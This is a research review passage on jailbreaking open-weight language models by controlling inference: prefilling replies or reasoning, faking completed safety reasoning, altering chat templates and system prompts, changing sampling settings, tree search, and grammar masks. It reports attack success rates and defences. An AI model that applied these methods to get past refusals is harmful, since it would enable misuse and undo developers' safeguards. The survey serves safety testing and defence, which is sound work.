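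A model can probably avoid a harmful task more easily after a generic agreement, because it can still offer a harmless version of what the user asked for. This is harder once the reply has named the harmful task and begun it.

Brůna and colleagues found nearly the same gap with only one try per request. They worked through providers' interfaces, but one of the models they tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has open weights. On 100 requests from the older AdvBench list, it refused every request without a prefill, while a fixed opening succeeded 19% of the time and a request-specific one 56%. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge, which is not ideal, but one of the researchers re-scored 100 of its replies by hand and agreed with 92% of the verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model, stayed at 1% with either opening, so not every model is this susceptible.

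This helps to reconcile the near-100% rates with the small effects that some other studies report. Kuo and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with one generic opening. The ASR rose from 13% to 20%, from 5% to 10% and from 7% to 11% on three lists of requests. They call these increases modest and note that a more elaborate prefill could do better. For the same model, Struppek and colleagues report an ASR of 93% with the best strategy and 98% when a success with any of the strategies counts.

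The studies used different requests and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The number of tries alone could also account for much of the gap. If every request were equally easy, an attack with an 11% chance per try would succeed at least once in five tries 44% of the time, and almost always in 115. In the February study, this Llama model gave a harmful reply for 93% of requests when the researchers sent each one unaltered 115 times. The best strategy's 93% with five tries is better evidence that prefilling helps, since the best group of five tries with unaltered requests reached 67%.

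A low success rate for one stock phrase therefore shows only that the phrase is weak. A defence tested against a handful of such phrases could look much stronger than it is, so Brugere and colleagues train theirs on 86 openings in varied styles and formats and test it on others.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning between special markers before they answer. An attacker can therefore prefill either the reasoning or the answer, and the model has a chance to reconsider before it answers.

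Struppek and colleagues mainly put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking typically wrote harmful content in the reasoning and then refused in the answer. In the successful cases the researchers read, the harmful part was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code.

Brůna and colleagues supplied an entire harmful chain of reasoning and left the answer to the model, and the ASR was about 0%. When they also supplied an opening for the answer, the ASR reached as much as 99%, depending on the model. The result near 0% is consistent with the February study because that study let the model continue the reasoning and counted what it wrote there, whereas here the attacker wrote all the reasoning and the judge graded only what the model added. Even after harmful reasoning, models in both studies could still refuse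 at the start of the answer, where the shallow account would expect refusal to be strongest.

#### GPT-OSS and the empty reasoning stage

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models resisted prefills in their reasoning much better. With all 115 prefills, the ASR for the 120-billion-parameter model was 25%. The model usually explained briefly why it should not help, then refused.

Struppek and colleagues then left the reasoning stage empty and put the prefill at the start of the answer. The any-strategy rate rose to 100% for this model and 99% for the 20-billion-parameter version. Harmful replies averaged 1,754 tokens, so they went well beyond a brief agreement to help. Even without a prefill, leaving the reasoning empty raised the larger model's rate over 115 tries from under 1% to 30%. Its refusals seem to depend largely on reasoning about the request first, and someone who runs the model can skip that step.

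Skipping the reasoning had the opposite effect on some other models when there was no prefill. The rate over 115 tries fell from 83% to 14% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 66% to 9% for Qwen3 32B. Some of this fall may come from how harmful text was counted, since a model that writes no reasoning can't put harmful text in it. But other research also suggests that reasoning can weaken refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to score how close a model was to refusing, based on its activations. In some reasoning models this score dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer, and cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals. The paper found little or no such drop in a Qwen3 thinking model, so this effect may not explain the Qwen3 32B result.

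*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds the same split between models. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B and two other models tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusing too much. No model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reasoning is therefore not a dependable defence. Where it does help, as in GPT-OSS, it helps only if the reasoning takes place and the model writes it itself.

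Skipping the model's reasoning isn't always simple. Researchers tried to end it early with a marker in Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next, but these models mostly kept reasoning anyway.

#### Partial resistance in Qwen3-Next Thinking

Qwen3-Next Thinking looks like the second most robust model in the table, after GPT-OSS with its reasoning intact. The best strategy succeeded on 32% of requests, and at least one strategy succeeded on 75%. These figures, too, depend heavily on the rule that both judges must agree. The 75% rises to 95.5% if GPT-OSS-Safeguard is the only judge, and to 100% if Qwen3Guard is. The judges may have disagreed about replies that help and then refuse, though the study doesn't settle this. The 75% is safer to read as a sign that this model's harmful replies were less clear-cut than as evidence that the attack can't work on a quarter of the requests.

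Openings tailored to a specific model also reduced its resistance. Struppek and colleagues wrote one that imitates how Qwen3-Next Thinking reasons about whether a request is harmful. Its ASR was 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy, and ending the reasoning soon afterwards raised this to 83.8%. A similar opening for GPT-OSS-120B reached 92.2% when placed in the reasoning stage, which had resisted general prefills. The researchers say this took little prompt engineering. These results weaken the case for defences that rely on a written assessment, because the attacker can write the assessment.

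### What the attack costs in ability

A high attack success rate (ASR) would matter less if the prefill made the model much less capable. Struppek and colleagues therefore tested prefills on harmless questions from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of the mathematics problems. When its reasoning was left empty, nearly every strategy lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points, and the three that did best overall lowered it by 17, 34 and 38. The average loss on the science questions was smaller, at 14.8 points. Most of the loss presumably comes from skipping the reasoning, because the tailored opening, which leaves the reasoning in place, lowered scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. The Qwen3-Next models also kept their reasoning, and most strategies lowered their mathematics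 scores little or not at all. The exceptions were the strategies that break up the text, which rarely worked as attacks.

An attacker who leaves the reasoning empty thus gets a less capable assistant. This may hardly matter for requests that only call for facts, but it could matter a lot for planning a complicated project or solving a technical problem. The study couldn't measure how much, because its harmful requests are mostly general and need little reasoning. The researchers expect prefilling to work on more specialised requests too, though perhaps with different success rates and quality. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, but assume that most were because the same models are accurate on harmless questions. This assumption is less certain for replies written without the usual reasoning.

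## Changing the chat template, role labels and system prompt

A prefill changes only the start of the model's reply. Someone who runs the model can also change the markers between turns, the speaker labels and the system prompt. Developers usually train a model to refuse using conversations in one chat template, so it may learn to refuse in text that looks like that template without learning to refuse in every other format.

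Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, treat a request in its template as a sequence of six pieces:

$$x = (b,\; r_1,\; m,\; e,\; b,\; r_2).$$

Here $b$ is a marker that opens a turn, $r_1$ the label "user", $m$ the message, $e$ a marker that closes the turn, and $r_2$ the label "assistant". If the message is "How are you", the last label signals that an assistant's reply comes next, so the model writes something like "I am doing well!" Without the template, the whole document is "How are you". The model might still answer, or it might finish the question with "doing today?", because it learned in pretraining to continue text of any kind.

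An attacker can remove the template, alter its markers and labels, write text under another speaker's role, or replace or delete the system prompt.

### Removing the template or borrowing another

Jiang and colleagues tested four small open-weight chat models on the 520 requests in AdvBench. They removed each model's template, then replaced it with either OpenAI's ChatML format or the simpler format used by the Vicuna model. They used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the replies.

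| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (its own) |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Removing the template raised the ASR for every model, but many of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful. For Vicuna, counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success gave an ASR of 90.6%, more than twice the classifier's figure.

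Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TemplateFuzz*, repeated the test on six models and found ASRs from 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 73.1% for DeepSeek-7B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Deleting the template lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 30% and Qwen2.5's by 23%, and often led to meaningless repetition. In such cases the model seems to lose much of its ability to act as an assistant, of which refusal is only one part. But Llama 2's accuracy fell by only 1.2% while its ASR rose to 28.9%, so a model can also lose some of its refusals and little else.

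When given another model's template, Llama 2 and Llama 3 still refused nearly everything, and Mistral gave fewer harmful replies than with its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers between templates. However, it did not transfer in Vicuna or in GPT-3.5, the only hosted model they tested whose interface let them change the format. GPT-3.5's attack success rate was 6.3% with its normal template, 76.9% with no template and 77.7% with Vicuna's.

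Removing the template can also strengthen other attacks. GPTFuzzer, a program that rewrites prompts to get past refusals, succeeded on 7.3% of requests to Llama 2 with the template and 83.3% without it.

### Altering labels and inventing earlier messages

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that adding even one character to the end of a chat template could get past a model's refusals. The study covered eight open models, and only four of the papers introducing them describe the template used in fine-tuning. A user who has to guess the template could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident.

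Shen and colleagues searched for such changes with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. Their search starts from a model's default template, and another language model rewrites one or more of five elements: the system message, earlier messages in the conversation, role labels, markers between turns, and the cue that starts the model's reply. The search favours templates that produce harmful replies more often without much loss of accuracy on MMLU, and alters those again.

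After 100 rounds on each of 12 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the best single template had an average ASR of 90.5% on AdvBench. Unaltered requests succeeded less than 3% of the time on 11 of the 12 models. MMLU accuracy fell by about 1%, so these templates avoid most of the damage caused by deleting the template.

The paper's headline figure of 98.2% is the share of requests for which at least one of the five best templates worked. This makes the figure less reliable, because the judge, a set of rules about wording, wrongly flagged 8% of harmless replies when checked against human labels. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of five harmless replies about a third of the time. The researchers also chose the templates using the same requests on which they report results, so the rates might be lower on other kinds of requests.

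To compare the elements, they let the search change only one at a time on Llama 2 7B.

| Element changed | ASR of the best template |
|---|---|
| Role labels | 27.3% |
| System message | 28.8% |
| Markers between turns | 55.2% |
| Cue that starts the reply | 55.6% |
| Earlier messages | 60.4% |
| Any combination | 95.6% |

The 95.6% for combined changes doesn't measure the template's effect alone, because changes to the starting cue include prefills. Inventing earlier messages worked best: the attacker writes both sides of an exchange in which the model appears to have agreed to help, and the model has no record of what it really wrote.

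The 55.2% for altered markers is consistent with Llama 2's near-total refusal in borrowed templates, because it comes from the best template in a search of 100 rounds, while each borrowed template was a single fixed choice. As with prefills, testing only one or two stock changes can make a model look much safer than it is.

### Replacing the system prompt

Some developers recommend a system prompt that tells the model to be safe, but a local user can delete it. How much protection this removes depends on the model. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports how often models complied with harmful requests under a default safety prompt and a shorter one. With the shorter prompt, compliance rose from 31% to 70% for an early Mistral model and from 10% to 29% for Vicuna, but fell from 22% to 5% for Orca 2. Llama 2 complied with at most 1% of the requests under either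 prompt. Its refusals evidently don't depend on the exact wording of a safety prompt, although Shen and colleagues' results show that a hostile system message can still weaken them.

A company that hosts a model can use the same controls to make it safer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) found that a safety-oriented template and system prompt together increased refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average, with no refusals of a set of harmless prompts. This may help prevent misuse by the company's customers, but anyone running the model locally can remove both the template and the system prompt.

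#### GPT-OSS and the instruction hierarchy

Model developers can also train their models to give some roles priority over others. GPT-OSS's template has five roles. When their instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a company hosting the model may let developers attach their own message to every prompt that they could use to get around the model's guardrails. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-OSS to follow the order above for system, developer and user messages.

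The model card reports how often the models followed the higher-ranking message when a user tried to override it. It compares the models with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model.

| Test | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Resisting a hijacked instruction | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Withholding a phrase, system message | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
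| Withholding a password, system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Withholding a phrase, developer message | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
| Withholding a password, developer message | 100.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The GPT-OSS models generally did worse than o4-mini, although they resisted known jailbreak prompts about as well. OpenAI says developers may therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. It suggests that developers could fine-tune the models to be more robust.

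Tests of the instruction hierarchy measure how well a model protects a host or developer from its users. A local user also writes the system message, so the hierarchy gives their instructions the highest priority. Better hierarchy training wouldn't restrain this user, and it might make a hostile system message more effective.

### Faking the end of safety reasoning

The GPT-OSS template also has markers that separate the model's reasoning from its answer, and OpenAI trained the model to use the reasoning stage to consider whether a request is allowed. If $y^{(r)}$ is the reasoning and $y^{(a)}$ the answer, then

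$$P(y^{(r)}, y^{(a)} \mid x) = P(y^{(r)} \mid x)\; P(y^{(a)} \mid x, y^{(r)}).$$

A model that refuses mainly because of its reasoning depends on the first factor. If an attacker supplies the reasoning, only the second factor matters.

Attackers can also put fake reasoning in the user's message. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) formatted this text as if the model had finished considering the request, and the model often went straight to its answer. On GPT-OSS, accessed through a hosting service, this simple version had an ASR of 57% to 70% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 88% to 96% for the larger one across five lists of requests.

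Their strongest method uses a detailed plan written by another model as the fake reasoning. With GPT-OSS running locally, they report that its success rate exceeded 90% on all five lists. Through the hosting service, it reached 88% to 92% on the smaller model and 94% to 97% on the larger one. Unaltered requests almost never succeeded. These rates average four judges, one of which counts any reply with a harm score above 0.1 as a success (the usual threshold is 0.5). The average harm scores through the hosting service were lower, at 0.65 to 0.78, but still very high for models that normally refuse.

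Results were weaker on three other reasoning models. The simple version scored at most 4% on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 21% on a small Qwen3 model and 18% on a small DeepSeek model. The Qwen and DeepSeek scores are identical on three of the five lists, which suggests a copying error. The strongest method scored between 28% and 74% on the three models, but on Qwen and DeepSeek it was often only slightly ahead of older prompt attacks. It did much better on two models trained specifically in safety reasoning, reaching 95% and 98%. The attack seems to work best on models that rely most on that reasoning.

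The attack can work without the template's markers. Chen and colleagues also optimised strings of text to make GPT-OSS-20B begin its answer immediately. These strings contained no template markers and had an attack success rate of 67% to 75%. Simple filters for markers or for the structure of the reply did not reliably stop adapted attacks.

Tests of the model's activations support the same conclusion. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether GPT-OSS-20B was reasoning or answering, and it was right 99.8% of the time. After fake reasoning, the classifier gave a probability above 99% that the model was answering. The researchers also copied activations from the reasoning stage of a run that ended in refusal into one that ended in compliance, which flipped the outcome for all 50 prompts. Fake reasoning also changed the model's conclusions on 80% of a set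 of factual questions, so the weakness probably comes from a general tendency to follow earlier reasoning, whoever wrote it.

### Does the template carry refusal or only trigger it?

Changing the template can weaken refusal for two possible reasons. The model may depend on the template's own tokens to determine whether to refuse. Or the template may only trigger refusal by indicating that the model is in a conversation with a user.

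*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin et al., 2025) provides evidence for the first explanation. The template normally places several tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, and the model processes them just before it chooses its first word. Leong and colleagues found that various models' safety decisions relied too heavily on information gathered at these positions. Making those decisions less dependent on the template also looked promising as a defence.

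The borrowed-template results favour the second explanation. Llama 3 refused almost as reliably in formats other than its own, so its refusals can't depend entirely on particular tokens. The two findings are still compatible, because a borrowed template also puts tokens between the request and the reply, and the model could gather the same information there.

GPT-OSS-20B is a clearer case of a model refusing without its template. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, sent it 30 harmful requests with the template removed. None succeeded when the model always chose the most likely token, and two succeeded with ordinary sampling. When the researchers also overrode its reasoning, six and seven succeeded, respectively. The sample is small, but the difference from Llama 3, where the success rate rose from 0% to 50% without the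 template, is too large to attribute to chance. This fits the earlier evidence that GPT-OSS's refusals depend largely on its reasoning.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found a milder dependence on the template in Llama 2 7B. After further training on tasks such as mathematics, the model became less safe with every template, but chat formats were generally safer than plain text.

Overall, it is more accurate to say that the chat template triggers refusal than that it carries it. The ability to refuse is in the weights, so a model may still refuse when the format is unfamiliar or missing. This matters more to a developer, who could train the model to refuse in many formats, than to an attacker, who only needs to find one format in which it complies.

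### The cost of training the weakness away

Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna this way on examples of their own attacks. After 20 passes through the data, removing the template or switching to ChatML no longer produced any harmful replies, and prefills succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. But Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and following instructions, fell from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10. The researchers call this a significant loss, equivalent to dropping from about the level of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to below the 7-billion-parameter version.

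A drop of 0.26 points on one test of one small model is weak evidence that a robust model must be less helpful. Two other defences, a safety reminder in the system prompt and a change to decoding, lowered the score by 0.21 and 0.35 points and gave much less protection. Stopping the training after five passes reduced the drop to 0.13 points, but the ChatML attack still succeeded on 33.3% of requests.

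The protection is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues tested the trained model on the same kinds of attack they had used to train it. They did not test it against an attacker who searches for new templates, as Shen and colleagues later did with other models.

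## Changing how the next token is chosen

Prefills and altered templates change the text that the model continues. An attacker can also leave the text alone and change the decoding.

The simplest control is the temperature, $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose that after a harmful request a refusing token has a logit of 6 and a complying token a logit of 2. The complying token then has a probability of 1.8% at temperature 1 and 11.9% at temperature 2.

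A real vocabulary also has tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens. If 50,000 of them have a logit of −10, together they get about 0.5% of the probability at temperature 1 but 94% at temperature 2, which makes the reply gibberish. Programs therefore usually discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, however improbable some of them are. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

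In the two-token example at temperature 1, top-p with $p = 0.9$ removes the complying token because the refusing token already has 98.2% of the probability. Top-k with $k = 5$ keeps both tokens. If the program applies the temperature before top-p, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the refusing token's probability to 88.1%, so the same top-p setting also keeps both.

Finally, the program can forbid a token by setting its logit to $-\infty$. This makes the token's probability exactly zero and redistributes the probability it had among the remaining tokens.

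### Changing only the sampling settings

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, by Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), was an early study of this kind of attack. It found that varying settings such as temperature was enough to make open models produce harmful replies substantially more often, as Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety training fits the default settings too closely.

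Howard and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on seven newer models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took the requests that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each at temperature 2, discarding unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the replies were still refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests received at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

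These replies weren't necessarily harmful. The lists include harmless requests that models sometimes refuse by mistake, and a reply can be evasive without refusing. The failures also seem to be concentrated in certain requests. If every reply had the same 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, 57% of requests would have at least one such reply in ten, well above what any of the models showed. (Some of the 8.1% were incoherent, which accounts for part of the gap.)

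Refusals hold up this well partly because they can be worded in many ways. On the requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused, 43% of samples at temperature 2 differed from the greedy decoding output within the first four tokens, but about half of those were still refusals in different words.

Temperature may matter more when a request is hard for the model to refuse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two reasoning models after extra safety training. On WildJailbreak, the harder of its two prompt sets, the attack success rate rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects.

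A host can counter much of this. Howard and colleagues' method decodes the first few tokens greedily and, if they begin a refusal, returns the greedy reply. This raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%, but someone running the model locally can leave out the check.

### Searching the tree of possible replies

Sampling mostly produces likely replies, so it's a slow way to find rare ones. The possible replies form a tree that branches at each token. With ten tokens allowed at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible replies of 20 tokens, far too many to check one by one.

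Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, turn this into a yes-or-no question they call the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a request $x$, a decoding procedure $D$ and a judge $J$, is there a reply $r$ that the judge counts as harmful and that is likely enough to matter? In symbols, they look for an $r$ with

$$P_D(r \mid x) \ge \epsilon\, L_{|r|} \quad\text{and}\quad J(x,r)=1.$$

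Here $L_n$ is the probability of the first $n$ tokens of a typical reply, and $\epsilon$ sets how much less likely a harmful reply may be. The threshold must depend on length because any particular long text is extremely improbable. If each token of a typical reply has a 50% chance, a particular 20-token reply has a probability of about one in a million, and a 200-token reply about one in $10^{60}$. A fixed threshold would exclude either nearly all long replies or hardly any short ones.

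The BOA program first samples a few replies normally. If none is harmful, it searches through partial replies, using a judge to score them and extending the most promising first. It tries unlikely tokens near the start, where refusal training has most of its effect, then follows the model's probabilities more closely to keep the text coherent.

The researchers ran BOA on 128 harmful requests with a limit of ten minutes each, using $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and decoding settings close to each model's defaults. For comparison, they ran plain sampling with the same number of tokens. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a harmful reply.

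| Model | Plain sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

BOA doubled the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, but for several models its advantage is only three or four requests out of 128. Finding a harmful reply proves that one exists, but a failed search is often inconclusive because BOA ran out of time. This happened on 41% of requests for Llama 3.1 70B and 70% for Llama 3.1 8B.

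False alarms are a bigger concern here than in ordinary tests because the fastest version of BOA judges nearly 10,000 sequences per request. Lin and colleagues adapted a grading method that agrees well with human graders. But they chose the grading model because it gave the highest discovery rate in a trial on Llama 2, which doesn't show that it was the most accurate.

#### Why top-k exposed more than top-p

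With Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful replies for over 90% of requests under top-k, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20, compared with 24.2% under the default top-p setting. As the two-token example shows, when a model strongly favours refusing, top-p can remove every alternative and leave nothing to search. Top-k always keeps some alternatives, and a search can follow one even if sampling would rarely choose it. The threshold also becomes easier to meet, because a typical reply is less probable when the procedure allows more variety.

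For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found nothing with the default settings but succeeded when the researchers changed them. They think this supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion that safety training overfits to the defaults. A simpler explanation may be that a model with the same logits would look safe under a narrow top-p setting and unsafe under top-k, whatever settings its developers used in training.

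Training can make harmful replies hard to reach. Lin and colleagues also tested BOA on a model hardened with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while teaching it to refuse. BOA found no harmful replies under its default settings and succeeded on only 2.3% of requests under top-k.

### Possible replies and likely ones

The tree can contain a harmful reply that no ordinary user ever sees. Lin and colleagues define $\epsilon$ by comparing the probability of one exact reply with that of another. If a typical reply has a chance of one in a million, $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ puts the threshold at one in ten billion. The definition therefore doesn't support their claim that this value corresponds to replies that may appear once in 10,000 generations. There may be many similar harmful replies whose combined probability is much higher, but BOA doesn't add up their probabilities.

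The results with a stricter threshold are more relevant to ordinary use. At $\epsilon = 1$, a harmful reply must be at least as probable as a typical reply of the same length, so someone might come across it without searching. BOA still found such a reply for 12.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, about half as many as at $10^{-4}$. Loosening the threshold to $10^{-8}$ raised the figure to only 31.3%, although BOA might have found more with more time.

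Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested conditions closer to normal use by sending 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. At temperature 0, the category changed between repeats for 7.8% of requests on average, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests this may be because replies are less coherent at that temperature.

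Much of the variation came from requests where the harm is debatable. By Larsen's measure, 89% of requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm. He also calculated that the median number of tries needed was two among the 13% of model–request pairs with at least one full compliance in 20 replies. This median leaves out rarer failures and doesn't apply to harmful requests in general.

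An ordinary user who asks one of these models once, with normal settings, will therefore usually get a refusal. Someone who controls decoding can keep trying until a rare reply appears, or search for it. But search is probably more useful for auditing a model than for attacking it. BOA needs a judge and up to ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor for each request, and it succeeded on 24% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, the best prefill strategy reached 93% on the same model in five tries. The two tests used different lists of requests and different judges, but writing the opening of a reply is clearly less work than searching for one.

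### Forbidding tokens and enforcing a grammar

Forbidding the usual first word of a refusal is a crude way to prevent refusals, because the model can refuse in other words. Suppose the only candidates for the next token are two that begin a refusal, with logits of 6 and 5, and one that begins a compliant answer, with a logit of 2. Forbidding the more likely refusal token raises the compliant token's probability from 1.3% to only 4.7%, since most of the freed probability goes to the other refusal token.

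A grammar mask can block nearly all of these wordings at once. A grammar is a set of rules for which texts are valid, such as the syntax of a programming language. At each step, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and forbids the rest. If $V_G(y_{<t})$ is the set of allowed tokens after the reply so far, the new probabilities are

$$P_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in V_G(y_{<t})} P_M(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

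for allowed tokens and zero for all others. With a Python grammar, for example, the model may write "I", because that could be the name of a variable, but it can't continue with "cannot", because no valid program begins that way. If only one token is allowed, the mask forces it, however improbable the model considers it.

Popular programs for running models locally include grammar-constrained decoding because it prevents syntax errors, and some hosted services offer it too. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) found that an ordinary Python grammar can also get past refusals. The study sent 502 requests for malicious code to five locally run models. With the grammar, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 54.9% to 81.8%, and the share of replies that actually implemented the malicious function rose from 36.6% to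 54.6%. The judge agreed with a human check on 87% of replies for the first measure and 85% for the second.

The effect varied a lot between models. On one of the two lists, the ASR rose from 26.9% to 82.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but only from 60.3% to 63.4% for Llama 3 8B. On the other list, forcing Llama to write code raised its ASR by 21 points, but the share of its replies that did what the request asked fell from 34.0% to 27.0%.

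A model can also refuse while following the grammar, by putting a refusal in a comment or writing a program that does nothing. GPT-5, a hosted model, often used a Python statement that does nothing. When Zhang and colleagues also forbade that statement, the ASR against GPT-5 on one list rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

They then trained three of the local models to write varied, harmless code unrelated to the request whenever they couldn't refuse in words. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this reduced the average ASR under the grammar from 83.1% to 5.6%, while training on ordinary refusals reduced it only to 77.4%. This suggests that the model had learned to refuse in prose but not to avoid helping in code. The defence also held up fairly well against an attacker who revised the grammar over ten rounds, with ASRs between 4% and 13% across the three models. However, it reduced Llama 3 8B's success rate on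 ordinary programming problems from 53.7% to 46.9%.

#### Reducing the reply to one letter

The tightest constraint of this kind allows only the letters A, B, C and D, as in a multiple-choice test. Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to starting a refusal and 4%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% to the four letters. Masking every other token raises the letters' probabilities to 80%, 10%, 6% and 4%. This removes the refusal but keeps the ratios between the letters, so their probabilities still reflect any relevant knowledge encoded in the model.

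*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) studied a weaker version of this constraint. The model was told to answer with a single letter, but every token remained available, so it could still refuse. The study focused on questions from WMDP, the set of test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, that Llama 3.1 8B refused in most attempts when they were open-ended. When these questions were presented as multiple choice without the instruction, the model gave the usual first token of a refusal a probability of about 50%. The instruction cut this to about 5%. The model chose the correct letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused.

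The instruction seems to weaken the refusal before the model produces any output. In open-ended questions, the refusal token's probability rises gradually from around layer 11 of Llama's 32. In the multiple-choice version, it stays near zero, while the correct letter's probability jumps between layers 15 and 18. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten of the components that contribute most to the letter, the refusal token's probability rose from under 1% to about 5%, which suggests that the two tokens compete. But the increase was small and did not occur in Qwen3-8B, the other model they tested.

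A real mask would block the refusal token even if the model gave it a 95% probability, so it wouldn't need to weaken the refusal first. Adding the instruction could still help an attacker, since the model would then be working towards an answer. A single multiple-choice letter is of little use to someone who needs instructions, and the person asking must already have a plausible list of answers. But the result matters for safety testing, because a high score on a multiple-choice test shows that the model has the knowledge, even if it refuses the same questions in conversation.

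## Steering a large model with the outputs of small ones

A grammar mask needs a fixed rule for which tokens to forbid. An attacker can instead use two small models to estimate, at each step, which tokens refusal training has made more or less likely, and adjust a large model's probabilities to match. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, call this the weak-to-strong attack. They first released the work in 2024, so most of the models they tested are now old. The adjusted probability of each token is

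$$\tilde P(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_L(y_t)\left(\frac{P_U(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where every probability depends on the request and the reply so far. $P_L$ comes from the large model, which refuses, and $P_S$ from a small model that also refuses. $P_U$ comes from an unsafe version of the small model, usually one that somebody has fine-tuned on a few harmful examples. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of logits, the program computes $z_L + \alpha(z_U - z_S)$ for each token and then applies the softmax as usual.

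The two small models share their pretraining and most of their knowledge. They give about the same probability to a word unrelated to refusal, so the ratio is close to 1 and has little effect on the large model's output. The ratio is far from 1 mainly where one small model is much more likely to refuse than the other. The attack relies on refusal training having changed the large model in a similar way.

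Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the small unsafe model 0.10 and 0.90, and the small safe model 0.90 and 0.10. The unsafe model's probability divided by the safe model's is 1/9 for refusing and 9 for complying. At strength 1, multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.106 and 0.45, and dividing by their sum gives compliance a probability of 0.81. At strength $\alpha$, the attack multiplies the original 1 to 19 odds of complying by $81^\alpha$, so the probability of complying is 0.32 at strength 0.5 and 0.997 at strength 2.

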